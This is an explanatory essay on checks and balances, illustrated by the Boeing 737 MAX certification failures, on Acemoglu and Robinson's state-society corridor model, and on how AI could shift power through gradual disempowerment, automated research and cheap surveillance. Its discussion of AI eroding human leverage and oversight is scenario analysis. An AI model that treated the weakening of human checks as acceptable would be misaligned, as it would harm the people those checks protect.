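# Countervailing power and the balance between state and society under AI

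## Markets, states and civil society as checks on one another

In a free society, no single body holds all the power. Governments make and enforce the law, firms control most production and jobs, and citizens organise in groups that belong to neither. Each can restrain the others, an arrangement best known as "checks and balances". In 1952, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote of "countervailing power", which grows on one side of a market in response to power on the other. More recently, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have placed liberty in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its society and a state too weak to serve it well.

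A *check* is an actor or arrangement that can stop another holder of power from doing something, or make doing it slow, expensive or embarrassing. Checks rarely stop an action outright. *Civil society*, often just "society", means citizens organised outside the state and the firm, in associations, unions, churches, movements and the press. Most newspapers are also businesses, but the press is included because reporters who investigate a company are working for their readers, at least when they do their job properly.

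### Three checks on one company

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people (Fortune, 2019). A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. Suspicion fell on flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input, based on a single sensor reading.

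The regulator acted first. On 13 March the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to ground the plane, and most of the world grounded it too. Few checks are stronger than a grounding order, because airlines may not fly the aircraft even if its maker objects.

Four days later *The Seattle Times* reported how the FAA had certified the plane, in the first article of a series that won a 2020 Pulitzer Prize. Its reporter Dominic Gates had interviewed current and former engineers who knew about the certification. Boeing's own safety analysis of MCAS, which it gave to the FAA, said the system could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised that limit after flight tests, and the version in service could move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time, out of a physical maximum of just under 5, and could do so again every time the pilot corrected it. FAA engineers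 who had read the analysis learned of the higher number only after the Lion Air crash, when Boeing sent a bulletin to airlines. Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS, and that Gates's account contained "significant mischaracterizations". The FAA said it had followed its standard process.

Boeing also faced competition from its European rival, Airbus. Airlines could buy the Airbus A320neo instead of the MAX, whose development was running nine months behind the A320neo's. Competition keeps a manufacturer attentive to its customers, and Boeing promised airlines savings of millions of dollars, partly because pilots of older 737s would need very little retraining. But several FAA experts told Gates that their managers, with the MAX behind schedule, had prodded them to hurry and to hand more of the safety work to Boeing. Competition for airlines' business thus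 weakened the agency that protects the people on board, a small example of the larger argument that social systems can weaken one another.

### Inside the government and outside it

The best-known theory of checks covers only the branches of a single government. In *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison asked what would keep the legislature, the executive and the courts from merging. He proposed giving the officeholders in each branch both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others, so that the separation would not depend on their virtue. In his words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A judge who defends the court's authority only out of pride of office still checks the other branches. Madison counted secure pay among the means, warning that if judges or the executive depended on the legislature for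 their pay, their independence in every other respect "would be merely nominal".

Madison considered these devices auxiliary to the primary control on a government, its dependence on the people. Much of the Boeing case involves that primary control or checks that lie outside government altogether. When Congress calls FAA officials to a hearing, one part of the government is checking another, as Madison's theory describes. Airbus and *The Seattle Times* hold no public office. Their power comes from customers and readers, and it doesn't depend on how the Constitution arranged the branches. The distinction matters because one sort of check can fail while the other works. A government may divide its powers neatly and face no organised society outside, or its branches may all favour the same industry, in which case their rivalry doesn't protect anyone that industry harms.

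Checks also differ in whether anybody has to decide to use them. *Explicit checks* are deliberate acts such as voting, suing or striking. *Implicit checks* arise because power-holders need people's work, taxes and obedience, which gives them a reason to keep people tolerably healthy, educated and willing even when nobody is protesting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to economies, cultures and states. A government that recruits soldiers from its own population can antagonise that population only so far, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit pressures on states may matter more than explicit ones. They add that people find implicit pressures hard to appreciate because no one has ever seen them absent.

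In practice the two are often hard to separate. In 2016 a senior Boeing engineer, whose job was to act on the FAA's behalf within the company, balked when managers wanted less stringent testing of the fire-suppression system around the MAX's engines. The other certification engineers in his unit agreed with him, and management eventually gave way after a senior engineer from outside the programme took his side. His refusal was explicit, but it had force because Boeing needed engineers like him to get the plane certified. Less than a month after his colleagues backed him, Boeing removed him from the programme, and an employer has much less to fear from objections when it can replace the people who make them.

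### Four questions to ask of a check

Some checks exist only on paper, and others turn out to be stronger than their formal powers suggest. Four questions help to tell them apart. They are a way of ordering the material and have no standing as a theory:

1. Does the check have resources of its own?
2. Can it see what the other side is doing?
3. Can it impose a cost?
4. What ties it to the people it should protect?

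Before the crashes, the FAA had the heaviest sanction of anyone but little else. Citing a lack of funding and resources, it had for years passed certification work to Boeing and relied on people paid by Boeing to monitor that work on its behalf. Madison's worry about pay in the branches of government applies here to a regulator and a firm. Boeing said that its processes ensured these employees acted independently, but former employees described heavy pressure from managers to keep to schedule and hold down costs. The removal of the engineer in 2016 suggests that someone who resisted this pressure could be removed.

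The FAA's lack of resources then left it poorly informed. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*, the agency gave Boeing nearly complete control over certification of the MAX, and some key officials did not know about important systems such as MCAS. An agency may have the power to ground every plane in the country without knowing that it has a reason to. The FAA is also accountable to passengers only indirectly, through a Congress and a president whom voters can remove.

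Airbus is a different kind of check on Boeing. It has its own money, needs nobody's permission to compete, and takes a sale from Boeing whenever an airline switches. But it sees the aircraft Boeing sells and presumably very little of Boeing's safety paperwork. Its customers are also airlines rather than passengers. Airlines care about crashes, but they also care about training bills, which are much easier to foresee.

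*The Seattle Times* could neither fine Boeing nor ground its aircraft. It had its own reporters, and engineers were willing to give them information anonymously to protect their jobs. Any pressure the newspaper put on Boeing came through other people who could act on what they read. The size of its effect is hard to judge because the lawsuits, congressional hearings and criminal investigation followed two crashes and a worldwide grounding as well as the newspaper's series. A newspaper's readers also overlap only loosely with the passengers on a given model of aircraft.

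Boeing, the FAA and the newspaper each lacked something, and to some extent they made up for one another. The newspaper published what the FAA's engineers could not safely say in their own names. Boeing then proposed a fix that closely matched the engineers' criticisms. MCAS would take readings from both sensors, move the tail less, and activate once instead of repeatedly. The newspaper could not make this repair compulsory, but the FAA could, and said it would. None of this happened in time for the people on the two flights, and checks are worth much less when they work only after a disaster.

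### Why AI raises the question

Implicit checks last only as long as power-holders need people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other things. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with humans across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave workers little else to move on to. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. A security service made up largely of machines would have fewer officers who might refuse an order. A company in Boeing's position might not need the stubborn engineer. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in most of these roles, not just some.

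AI also strengthens whoever commands it. A government can use it to watch far more people than it could hire officers to watch, and a firm can produce legal filings and lobbying material at very little cost. Those who check governments and firms can benefit too. If an understaffed regulator can get the flight-test records, it could use software to compare them with every figure in a safety analysis, and that software ought to catch a discrepancy like 0.6 versus 2.5 degrees. Which side gains depends a great deal on who has the better systems and who has access to the data.

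Some of the most detailed evidence of how far the substitution has gone comes from AI research itself, where companies have started to publish measurements of what their agents do. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, typically with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training runs of new models to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are the company's own estimates, and OpenAI says that humans remain central to the work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*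 (2026) adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

Anthropic, another leading developer, has had an outside assessment. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four researchers spend 11 weeks at the company and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used mainly as an assistant while remaining in control.

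AI's results look less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. METR included some in its next round of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. His reading and METR's are partly compatible, because AI could double the pace of measured progress at a company and still be unable to run the company's research.

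METR is also a check, and the four questions apply to it too. Its researchers do not work for the company they examine, which is an improvement on the arrangement at Boeing, but they depend on that company for access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies, and METR got its access because Anthropic invited it in. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR's ability to act as a check for this reason. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to verify, but defended it because the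 details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason has some merit, but outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material it covers.

METR cannot fine Anthropic or halt a training run, but it can publish. The public knows that most of the key evidence is missing because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

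## How state and society compete for power

Earlier budgets, laws and habits had determined how strong the checks on Boeing were. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, have a theory of how such checks strengthen or weaken across a whole country. They treat politics as a race between the people who run the state and everyone else. If the two sides start roughly level, each pushes the other to keep getting stronger, and the country ends up with a capable state and a society that can stand up to it. If one side starts far ahead, the other gives up, and the stronger side then has little reason to keep building its strength either.

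Acemoglu and Robinson first set out their mathematical model in a 2017 working paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*. Their book *The Narrow Corridor* followed in 2019, and *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) presented the finished model in the *American Political Science Review*. The model has three long-run outcomes. In a *despotic state* (the book's "Despotic Leviathan"), the elite dominates society. In a *weak state* ("Absent Leviathan"), society dominates and hardly any central authority develops. In an *inclusive state* ("Shackled Leviathan"), both sides are strong. "Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign power that keeps order. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives China as an example of a Despotic Leviathan and Lebanon as a modern example of an Absent one.

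### Two players and what they build

The *elite* controls the state. *Society* is everyone else, which in the working paper includes local elites as well as ordinary citizens. Each side has a stock of capacity that runs from 0 to 1. State capacity, *s*, is the ability to carry out decisions across a territory, and is usually measured by how much tax a government can raise. Societal capacity, *x*, is people's ability to organise and act together, whether by voting, striking, protesting or fighting.

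Both kinds of capacity can benefit everybody. Taxes can pay for roads and courts, and organised people can manage shared resources, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented. But taxes can also pay for soldiers to break up a protest, and villagers who have learned to run a pasture together will find it easier to organise a revolt.

State and society also strengthen themselves in response to each other. To show how society responds to the state, Acemoglu and Robinson draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied protest in Britain. In the mid-eighteenth century, protests there were mostly about local people and issues. Between 1758 and 1833 they became national, and people increasingly organised them through clubs and associations founded for the purpose. Tilly attributed much of the change to the growth of the British state, which was raising more revenue and hiring more staff.

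In the model, time passes in short periods of length Δ. In each period society chooses an investment iₓ and the elite chooses an investment iₛ. Capacity wears away at a rate δ, so a side that invests nothing gets weaker:

x(t) = x(t − Δ) + iₓ(t)Δ − δΔ

s(t) = s(t − Δ) + iₛ(t)Δ − δΔ

Investment has an ordinary cost, cₓ(iₓ) for society, in which each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. There is also a surcharge for a side whose capacity is below a threshold, γₓ:

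cost to society = cₓ(iₓ) + max{γₓ − x, 0} · iₓ

The second term grows the further society's capacity is below the threshold, and disappears once capacity passes it. The elite's cost has the same form, with cₛ, γₛ and *s*. Capacity is therefore hardest to build at the start. Before Britain's excise tax could work, the government had to recruit, train, pay and supervise officers all over the country. Extending the system afterwards was much cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson think the same applies to a protest movement, whose first organisations are the hardest to create.

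### A contest with some luck in it

Together the two sides produce an output f(x, s), and they compete for the whole of it. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ is a random number that stands for everything nobody can foresee, such as bad weather on the day of a battle. H is the probability distribution of σ, so the elite wins with probability H(s − x) and society with probability H(x − s). The two sides need not actually fight. If they agree on the odds, they can divide the output accordingly, and their incentives stay the same.

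A little extra capacity raises a side's chance of winning by h(s − x), where h is the density of H, or how likely σ is to fall near a given value. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that h is symmetric with a single peak at zero, so small strokes of luck are more common than large ones. Extra capacity then helps both sides equally, and it helps most when they are level. One more regiment may decide a close contest but will hardly affect a lopsided one. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers had found a similar pattern in races, where a competitor who falls far behind stops trying and the leader, no longer under pressure, slows down too.

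Acemoglu and Robinson begin by fixing output at 1, regardless of the capacities of state and society, so neither side builds capacity to make the country richer. This lets them show that the contest for power alone can produce all three outcomes.

### Why there are three outcomes

Each side invests until the gain from a little more capacity equals its cost. As the periods become very short, this gives

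h(x − s) = cₓ′(ẋ + δ) + max{γₓ − x, 0}

h(s − x) = cₛ′(ṡ + δ) + max{γₛ − s, 0}

Here ẋ and ṡ are the rates at which the capacities change, and cₓ′ and cₛ′ are the costs of one more unit of investment. Solving for the rate of change gives, for society,

ẋ = max{(cₓ′)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

and the equation for ṡ is the same with the players swapped. The inverse function (cₓ′)⁻¹ turns a gain into the amount of investment that it justifies. Capacity grows when that amount is larger than δ and shrinks when it is smaller.

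To keep its capacity steady, a side must therefore invest exactly δ, and the last unit of that investment costs c′(δ). Acemoglu and Robinson assume that this last unit is worth its cost when the sides are level, so h(0) is greater than c′(δ). They also assume that when the gap is as wide as possible, even the first unit of investment is not worth its cost.

In the inclusive state, both capacities are at 1. The gap between them is zero and the gain is at its highest, so neither side lets its capacity fall. If a small shock lowers one capacity, the gap stays narrow and both return to 1.

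Suppose society has no capacity, so the gap is *s*. The elite settles where h(s) = cₛ′(δ). By assumption, the gain exceeds the cost at the threshold γₛ and is below it at 1. Since h decreases steadily between these points, the two are equal at exactly one level, which is less than 1. Society faces the same gain as the elite, but the marginal cost of its first unit is cₓ′(0) + γₓ, which is assumed to exceed the elite's marginal cost of maintaining its capacity. Society therefore stays at zero, and the state is despotic. The same argument with the elite and society exchanged gives the weak state.

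### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. The prize is 1, and the gain from more capacity is 1 minus the gap between the sides. The threshold is 0.35, the value Acemoglu and Robinson use in their simulation. A unit of capacity costs 0.5 below the threshold and 0.3 above it. For simplicity, costs are constant within each range and both sides build at the same pace.

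In a country where the state is at 0.6 and society at 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the gain from investing is 0.7. That gain is more than either side must give up to invest. Both sides therefore invest, even though society must give up more, and both eventually reach 1.

In another country the state is at 0.9 and society at 0.1. The gap is 0.8, the gain is only 0.2, and both sides stop building capacity. The elite already wins 98% of the time, and going from 0.9 to 1 would cost it 0.03 but raise its chance of winning only to 99.5%, a gain worth 0.015. Since capacity wears away, society then falls to zero and the state to 0.7, where the gap is 0.7 and the gain of 0.3 just equals the cost of upkeep. The dominant state ends up with less capacity than the one that had a rival, because its elite no longer has to compete.

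The threshold matters most at gaps between 0.5 and 0.7. At a gap of 0.6 the gain is 0.4, which is enough for a side above the threshold to keep building but too little for a side below it, so a modest lead becomes permanent. The threshold also explains why despotism is hard to leave. When the state is at 0.7, society has to get from zero to above 0.2 before the gain from further effort exceeds the 0.5 a unit needed to justify it. If a gain of 0.3 were always enough for both sides, nothing would keep society at zero while the elite stayed at 0.7.

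In the inclusive state, once both sides' capacities have reached 1, each side wins half the time, just as if neither had built any capacity. Robinson told the magazine *Prospect* that state and society "sort of stand still" in this race, like Alice and the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, and the book calls this the *Red Queen effect*. If output were fixed, the effort both sides put into building capacity would be wasted. The contest explains why they build it, but the country benefits only if capacity also raises output, which the article allows for in its appendix.

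The result also depends on how far ahead people look. In the basic model, each generation cares only about the current contest. When Acemoglu and Robinson let the players plan ahead, all three outcomes remain possible if the players are impatient enough. If they are patient enough, the country ends up with an inclusive state wherever it starts. Acemoglu and Robinson consider impatience realistic because ruling families die out and states lose wars. They may well be right about early modern princes, but the theory can explain lasting despotism only if people plan a fairly short way ahead.

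### One shock, three results

Tilly also wrote that "war made the state", and many scholars have looked for causes like this that push every country in the same direction. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that no such cause exists, because the effect of a shock depends on where a country was when the shock arrived. Suppose that three countries face the same military threat and each adds 0.15 to its state capacity, with the same prices and threshold as in the example above.

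| Country | Society | State before | Gain before | State after | Gain after | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Inclusive instead of weak |
| B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 | Despotic instead of inclusive |
| C | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | Weak, as before |

In country A, building up the state was not worth 0.5 a unit before the threat, but afterwards it is. In country B, society was keeping up with the state, but the threat makes the gap too wide. Society's capacity falls to zero, and the state eventually returns to its starting level of 0.7, when without the threat it would have reached 1. In country C, the same push is too small to matter. The same reasoning applies to anything else that strengthens one side, including a new technology such as AI.

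### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

As historical evidence, the article compares Switzerland, Brandenburg-Prussia and Montenegro, which Acemoglu and Robinson consider similar at the start and very different at the end. Switzerland and Brandenburg-Prussia shared Germanic and feudal institutions. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous, lived largely from herding, and had clans and blood feuds. On this account, the three differed around 1600 mainly in how much of a state they already had. Montenegro had none, the Swiss cantons had a loose one, and Brandenburg's was stronger and more centralised.

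The Swiss confederation began in 1291, when men from Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to help one another and agreed on a way to settle disputes. Their charter barred any judge who had paid for his office or came from outside, including those of their nominal overlord, the Habsburg Duke of Austria. Habsburg armies tried to suppress them but lost at Morgarten in 1315 and at Sempach in 1386. The continuing threat gave independent-minded cantons a reason to accept some central authority, and from 1415 their delegates met regularly. The cantons had their own assemblies throughout, so this central authority developed among people who were used to governing themselves.

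In Prussia, by contrast, the state came to dominate society. Frederick William became its ruler in 1640, during the Thirty Years War, in which Brandenburg may have lost half its population. He wanted an army, but to raise taxes for it he had to negotiate with the Estates, assemblies in which the nobility had a chamber. In 1653 Brandenburg's Estates granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let him collect the money himself, in return for a tax exemption for the nobles. His collectors became the beginnings of a bureaucracy, and he was soon taxing without the Estates' consent. He took away their militias, his government arrested or intimidated their leading activists, and by 1659 they dealt only with local matters. This is the article's best illustration of the threshold, because a single grant paid for the staff who enabled him to tax without asking the Estates again.

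Montenegro's clans kept a state from forming. Their ruler was a bishop, the Vladika, who could not coerce them. Two clans revolted in the 1840s when the Vladika Njegoš tried to set up a senate and a guard. When his successor Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, three clans declared themselves an independent state, and a member of one of them assassinated him in 1860. Constant war with the Ottomans encouraged the clans to coordinate, but never enough to produce a government. Life without a government was dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the Montenegrin writer Milovan Djilas, who wrote that other Montenegrins had killed both his grandfathers, his father and an uncle.

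The model implies that the Swiss state should have ended up more capable than the Prussian one, and Acemoglu and Robinson try to test this with tax figures. Prussian taxes came to about 5% of national income in 1860. Swiss federal taxes were only about 1.8%, but the cantons also levied taxes, for which Acemoglu and Robinson found no historical totals. Local income taxes were more than 11 times federal ones in 1965 and five times in 2018. From these ratios, they estimate that Switzerland raised about 10% of national income in 1860, twice the Prussian share. They call the estimate conservative, but it is weak evidence because it applies modern ratios to a period a century earlier. Tax revenue also measures only one kind of capacity, and a comparison of armies would presumably have put Prussia well ahead.

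### Predictions and tests

Three of the model's predictions can be tested. First, among countries with equally organised societies, those that start with moderately strong states should end up with more state capacity than those that start with very weak or very strong ones. This contradicts Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, who argued that a strong state must come before democracy. Second, the longer a country has been despotic or weak, the harder that should be to change, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson do not expect China to become democratic simply because it has modernised. Third, if the same shock strengthens the state in two countries with equally strong societies, the country whose state was already stronger should be more likely to turn despotic.

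The most direct test of the theory so far is Murphy and O'Reilly's *The Expansive Corridor* (2023), which traced the strength of state and society in each country over time. Contrary to the theory, it found very little evidence that a balance between the two predicted improvement in both. It measured the state using an index Murphy and O'Reilly had built earlier, which covers fiscal capacity, control over territory, the rule of law and public goods, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022). On that index, countries with more war in their past tend to have more capable states. This supports Tilly on average, though there can still be exceptions like country B.

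*Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, a working paper by Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), partly repeated the exercise for 48 countries between 1855 and 2015. Nearly all of them improved on both measures, whether they were inside the corridor or not. This fits poorly with the model, in which the losing side should wither away. No country outside the corridor moved much closer to having no state or no organised society. Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that economic growth or ideas from abroad raised both measures everywhere over this period, but then the contest between state and society explains less of modern history than they claim.

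Hanioğlu and Yücel also divided the corridor into parts. Countries inside it that scored below average on both measures had about a 10% chance per decade of moving to a better part. For countries outside it, the chance of getting there was 16% if the state was too strong but only 9% if it was too weak, according to a table in the working paper. Hanioğlu and Yücel take the 16% figure as a sign that a developing country has better prospects outside the corridor, but the advantage applies only to countries with overly strong states. If it is real, it supports Huntington and Fukuyama.

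How much these tests prove depends on the measurements. The model subtracts one capacity from the other as if both were measured in the same units, but nobody knows how much civic participation equals a given amount of tax collection. Researchers put both on a standard scale and then choose how wide to make the corridor, because the theory doesn't specify a width. Hanioğlu and Yücel admit that theirs is wide. The measure of society is a rating of participation in civil society, which may not capture whether people could resist the government if they had to.

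State capacity is also hard to define and measure. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that most writers divide it into taxing, keeping order and providing public goods, while *The Narrow Corridor* defines it much more loosely. Vaccaro found in a doctoral thesis that the available measures agree closely, yet replacing one with another in existing studies could completely change the conclusions. The failed tests therefore do not refute the theory, but it hasn't earned much confidence either, because nobody can measure its concepts well enough to refute it.

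### Other objections

A sceptic might also say that almost any history could be made to fit the model, because Acemoglu and Robinson picked their three countries for their very different outcomes and no one measured the capacities of state and society in 1600. They say only that it is "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the inclusive region and that war pushed it out. They respond that comparing similar places with different outcomes is a standard method, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century, and that they use it to illustrate a mechanism. This is fair, but it means the cases do not test the model. Dixit (2021) says in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of the book, that it should have reckoned with examples that go against its thesis.

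The political scientist Yuhua Wang objects to relying so heavily on starting points to explain how countries develop. In *State-in-Society 2.0*, he calls it too stylised to say that the state has dominated Chinese society without a break since the Qin dynasty. Hanioğlu and Yücel's data support this objection, at least for recent times. They class China's state as too strong in only 41% of the years they sampled, and as too weak in 29%.

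In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu said that the theory emphasises what individuals and societies choose to do, and that democracy and liberty "don't originate from checks and balances or from clever institutional design" but from people mobilising to defend themselves. Madison might have partly agreed, since he too thought a government's dependence on the people came first. The theory's equations, however, leave little to choose once the starting point and the costs are given. Luck decides who wins each contest, but the loser keeps all its capacity for the next one. The article's history is harsher than its model, because in Prussia Frederick William used his victories to disarm the Estates.

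Some of the criticism comes from people who distrust the state more than Acemoglu and Robinson do. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whose review the Mercatus Center summarises, complains that they want an ever bigger state as long as someone restrains it, and that they neglect the ideas that made the modern world liberal. The Independent Institute published a review arguing that the book equates statelessness with lawlessness, when stateless societies often have workable rules of their own. Acemoglu and Robinson do acknowledge such rules, which they call the "cage of norms", but argue that they prevent violence only by restricting people's lives. In Montenegro the rules did not prevent violence, although one country cannot show whether they work in general.

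Wang and Dixit think the categories "state" and "society" are too coarse. Social elites often do the state's work, and officials have family and friends outside the state. The difficulty appears in the article's own cases, where Swiss nobles and abbots count as part of the elite because the Habsburgs backed them against the communes, while the Prussian nobles in the Estates count as society.

Firms are even harder to place. A company like Boeing belongs to society when it resists a regulator, and to the elite when the regulator depends on it for staff and information. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that a company takes one side or the other in any one dispute, and that two players are enough to show how a race for capacity works. That is probably true for Prussia in 1653, but it is less convincing for a country where a few companies have more money and expertise than the officials who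 supervise them, because the model has no place for a company that gains power over both the government and the public.

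## How AI could shift the balance between state and society

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a new technology can push a country out of the corridor if it strengthens one side much faster than the other. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could strengthen either side in this way. They define AGI as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A government with such a system could watch its citizens closely and run the country with far fewer officials, so it would need less cooperation from anyone. If companies, campaigners and criminals adopted AGI before the government did, they could become too powerful, or too hard to track, for the government to tax and police.

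Technology has shifted the balance between state and society before. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work favoured democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. AI could just as easily shift the balance toward the state.

### Decisions, agencies and votes

Bullock and colleagues trace AI's effects on government at three levels: individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and how citizens tell the government what they want.

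Officials still make most government decisions. The US government began keeping an inventory of its uses of AI in 2023 and listed more than 1,000, most of which gathered data, simplified it or advised an official. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to take over many of the decisions and think it could make some of them fairer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a high share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for its rule-following software. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Better software could take people's circumstances into account and work through the complicated returns of the rich.

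But cheap enforcement can also go too far. Under *perfect enforcement*, the authorities detect and punish every breach of a rule, however small. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator recalled Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software because it let cars roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions. It is illegal, but a police officer can choose to overlook it. Bullock and colleagues argue that because the regulator can see every rolling stop a self-driving car makes, it can insist on a level of obedience that would seem draconian if applied to people.

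A badly written rule can be tolerable as long as nobody enforces it strictly. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, because it would expose outdated laws and create pressure to change them. That benefit depends on a legislature that responds to complaints, and a government that needs less consent has less reason to respond. Tesla's case is also mild, because a carmaker can rewrite its software. A person penalized for every late form and every parking mistake would find it much harder to adapt.

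In government agencies, software has already replaced some of the officials who used to meet the public and use their judgement. Researchers call the result a "system-level" bureaucracy. AGI could extend it to work that now requires judgement, perhaps through a single system that copies itself for every task. Separate AI agents could also fill the posts in an ordinary hierarchy. Bullock and colleagues think the centralisation of control may be the most important danger here, because a few people could end up making all the decisions. Even if AI agents filled the same posts, there might no longer be anyone willing to question an order or tell a journalist about it.

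Governments may take a long time to get that far. Bullock and colleagues describe a field trial in which software flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

AI could enormously increase citizens' input into government. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict a person's political preferences from a short profile, and Bullock and colleagues imagine "digital twins" accurate enough to vote or comment on someone's behalf. They think it would be reasonable to use a twin that was right 99% of the time as a proxy on issues a person had no time to study. They also ask whether twins would be accurate, whether someone could manipulate them, and whether people would lose some dignity by delegating their politics. Digital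 twins also add nothing to societal capacity, since they can't go on strike or join a street protest. A government might therefore receive far more opinions than it does today from citizens who could no longer force it to act on those opinions.

### Hammond's receding state

Samuel Hammond argued in *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that liberal governments were likely to become weaker relative to the rest of society. The essay series was republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works. Hammond argues that governments tend to grow when monitoring gets easier. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and telegraphs helped the US federal bureaucracy expand between 1817 and 1905 by letting politicians monitor distant officials.

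AI makes monitoring cheaper still. Hammond expects private organisations to gain more from this than the state, because they adopt AI faster and because constitutional rights restrain the government much more than they restrain companies. His example is a nearly perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would protect a suspect who refused to take the test. Federal law bars employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but nobody could enforce that law once employers could run the test on a secret recording of an employee's face.

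The September essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series projects this forward to about 2045, assuming that the US government hardly changes. In its scenario, income shifts from wages to capital in the early 2030s, AI tax advisers make everyone's affairs more complicated, and the IRS audits a far smaller share of returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so more disputes go to private arbitration. Regulators cannot keep track of the economy, and they enforce only a small fraction of their rules. People start to buy services that the state provides badly, from schooling to neighbourhood surveillance. By the 2040s, the country avoids being a failed state only because of a few scattered small jurisdictions that largely govern themselves.

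Hammond calls this informed speculation, and the dates deserve little weight. The scenario is useful mainly because it includes things people can check long before 2045, such as audit rates and court backlogs. He also expects governments to be tempted to impose a totalitarian clampdown once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. A country could therefore leave the corridor on the weak-state side and then move abruptly towards despotism.

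### Acemoglu's weakened society

Acemoglu has applied the corridor to AI, and he worries more about society than about the state. In *Creating another wave of democracy* (2024), a foreword for the Atlantic Council, he wrote that AI was helping autocrats to suppress dissent and, more fundamentally, was distorting political debate in democracies. In *Written Testimony* (2023) for a US Senate committee, he had warned that a few companies, as well as governments, could gain the power to mislead people as they chose. He did not believe at the time that AGI was feasible within the next several decades, but his argument requires only ordinary automation.

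Acemoglu's statements in 2026 are largely about work. Talking to Mounk, in *Daron Acemoglu on Why Liberalism Became a Victim of Its Own Success*, he said that a liberal democracy, unlike a dictator, cannot last long without popular support. After the Second World War, companies that wanted to produce more had to hire more workers, and unions and labour laws made them pay those workers properly. People shared in the growth and had a reason to support the system. Automation breaks this link, because a company can now expand while it lays people off. Kulveit and colleagues ask why rulers would go on caring about people they no longer need, while Acemoglu asks why those people would go on defending democracy. His research with colleagues across many countries, which he summarises in the Atlantic Council foreword, found that living in a democracy makes people support it only if it delivers such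 things as growth, good public services and low inequality.

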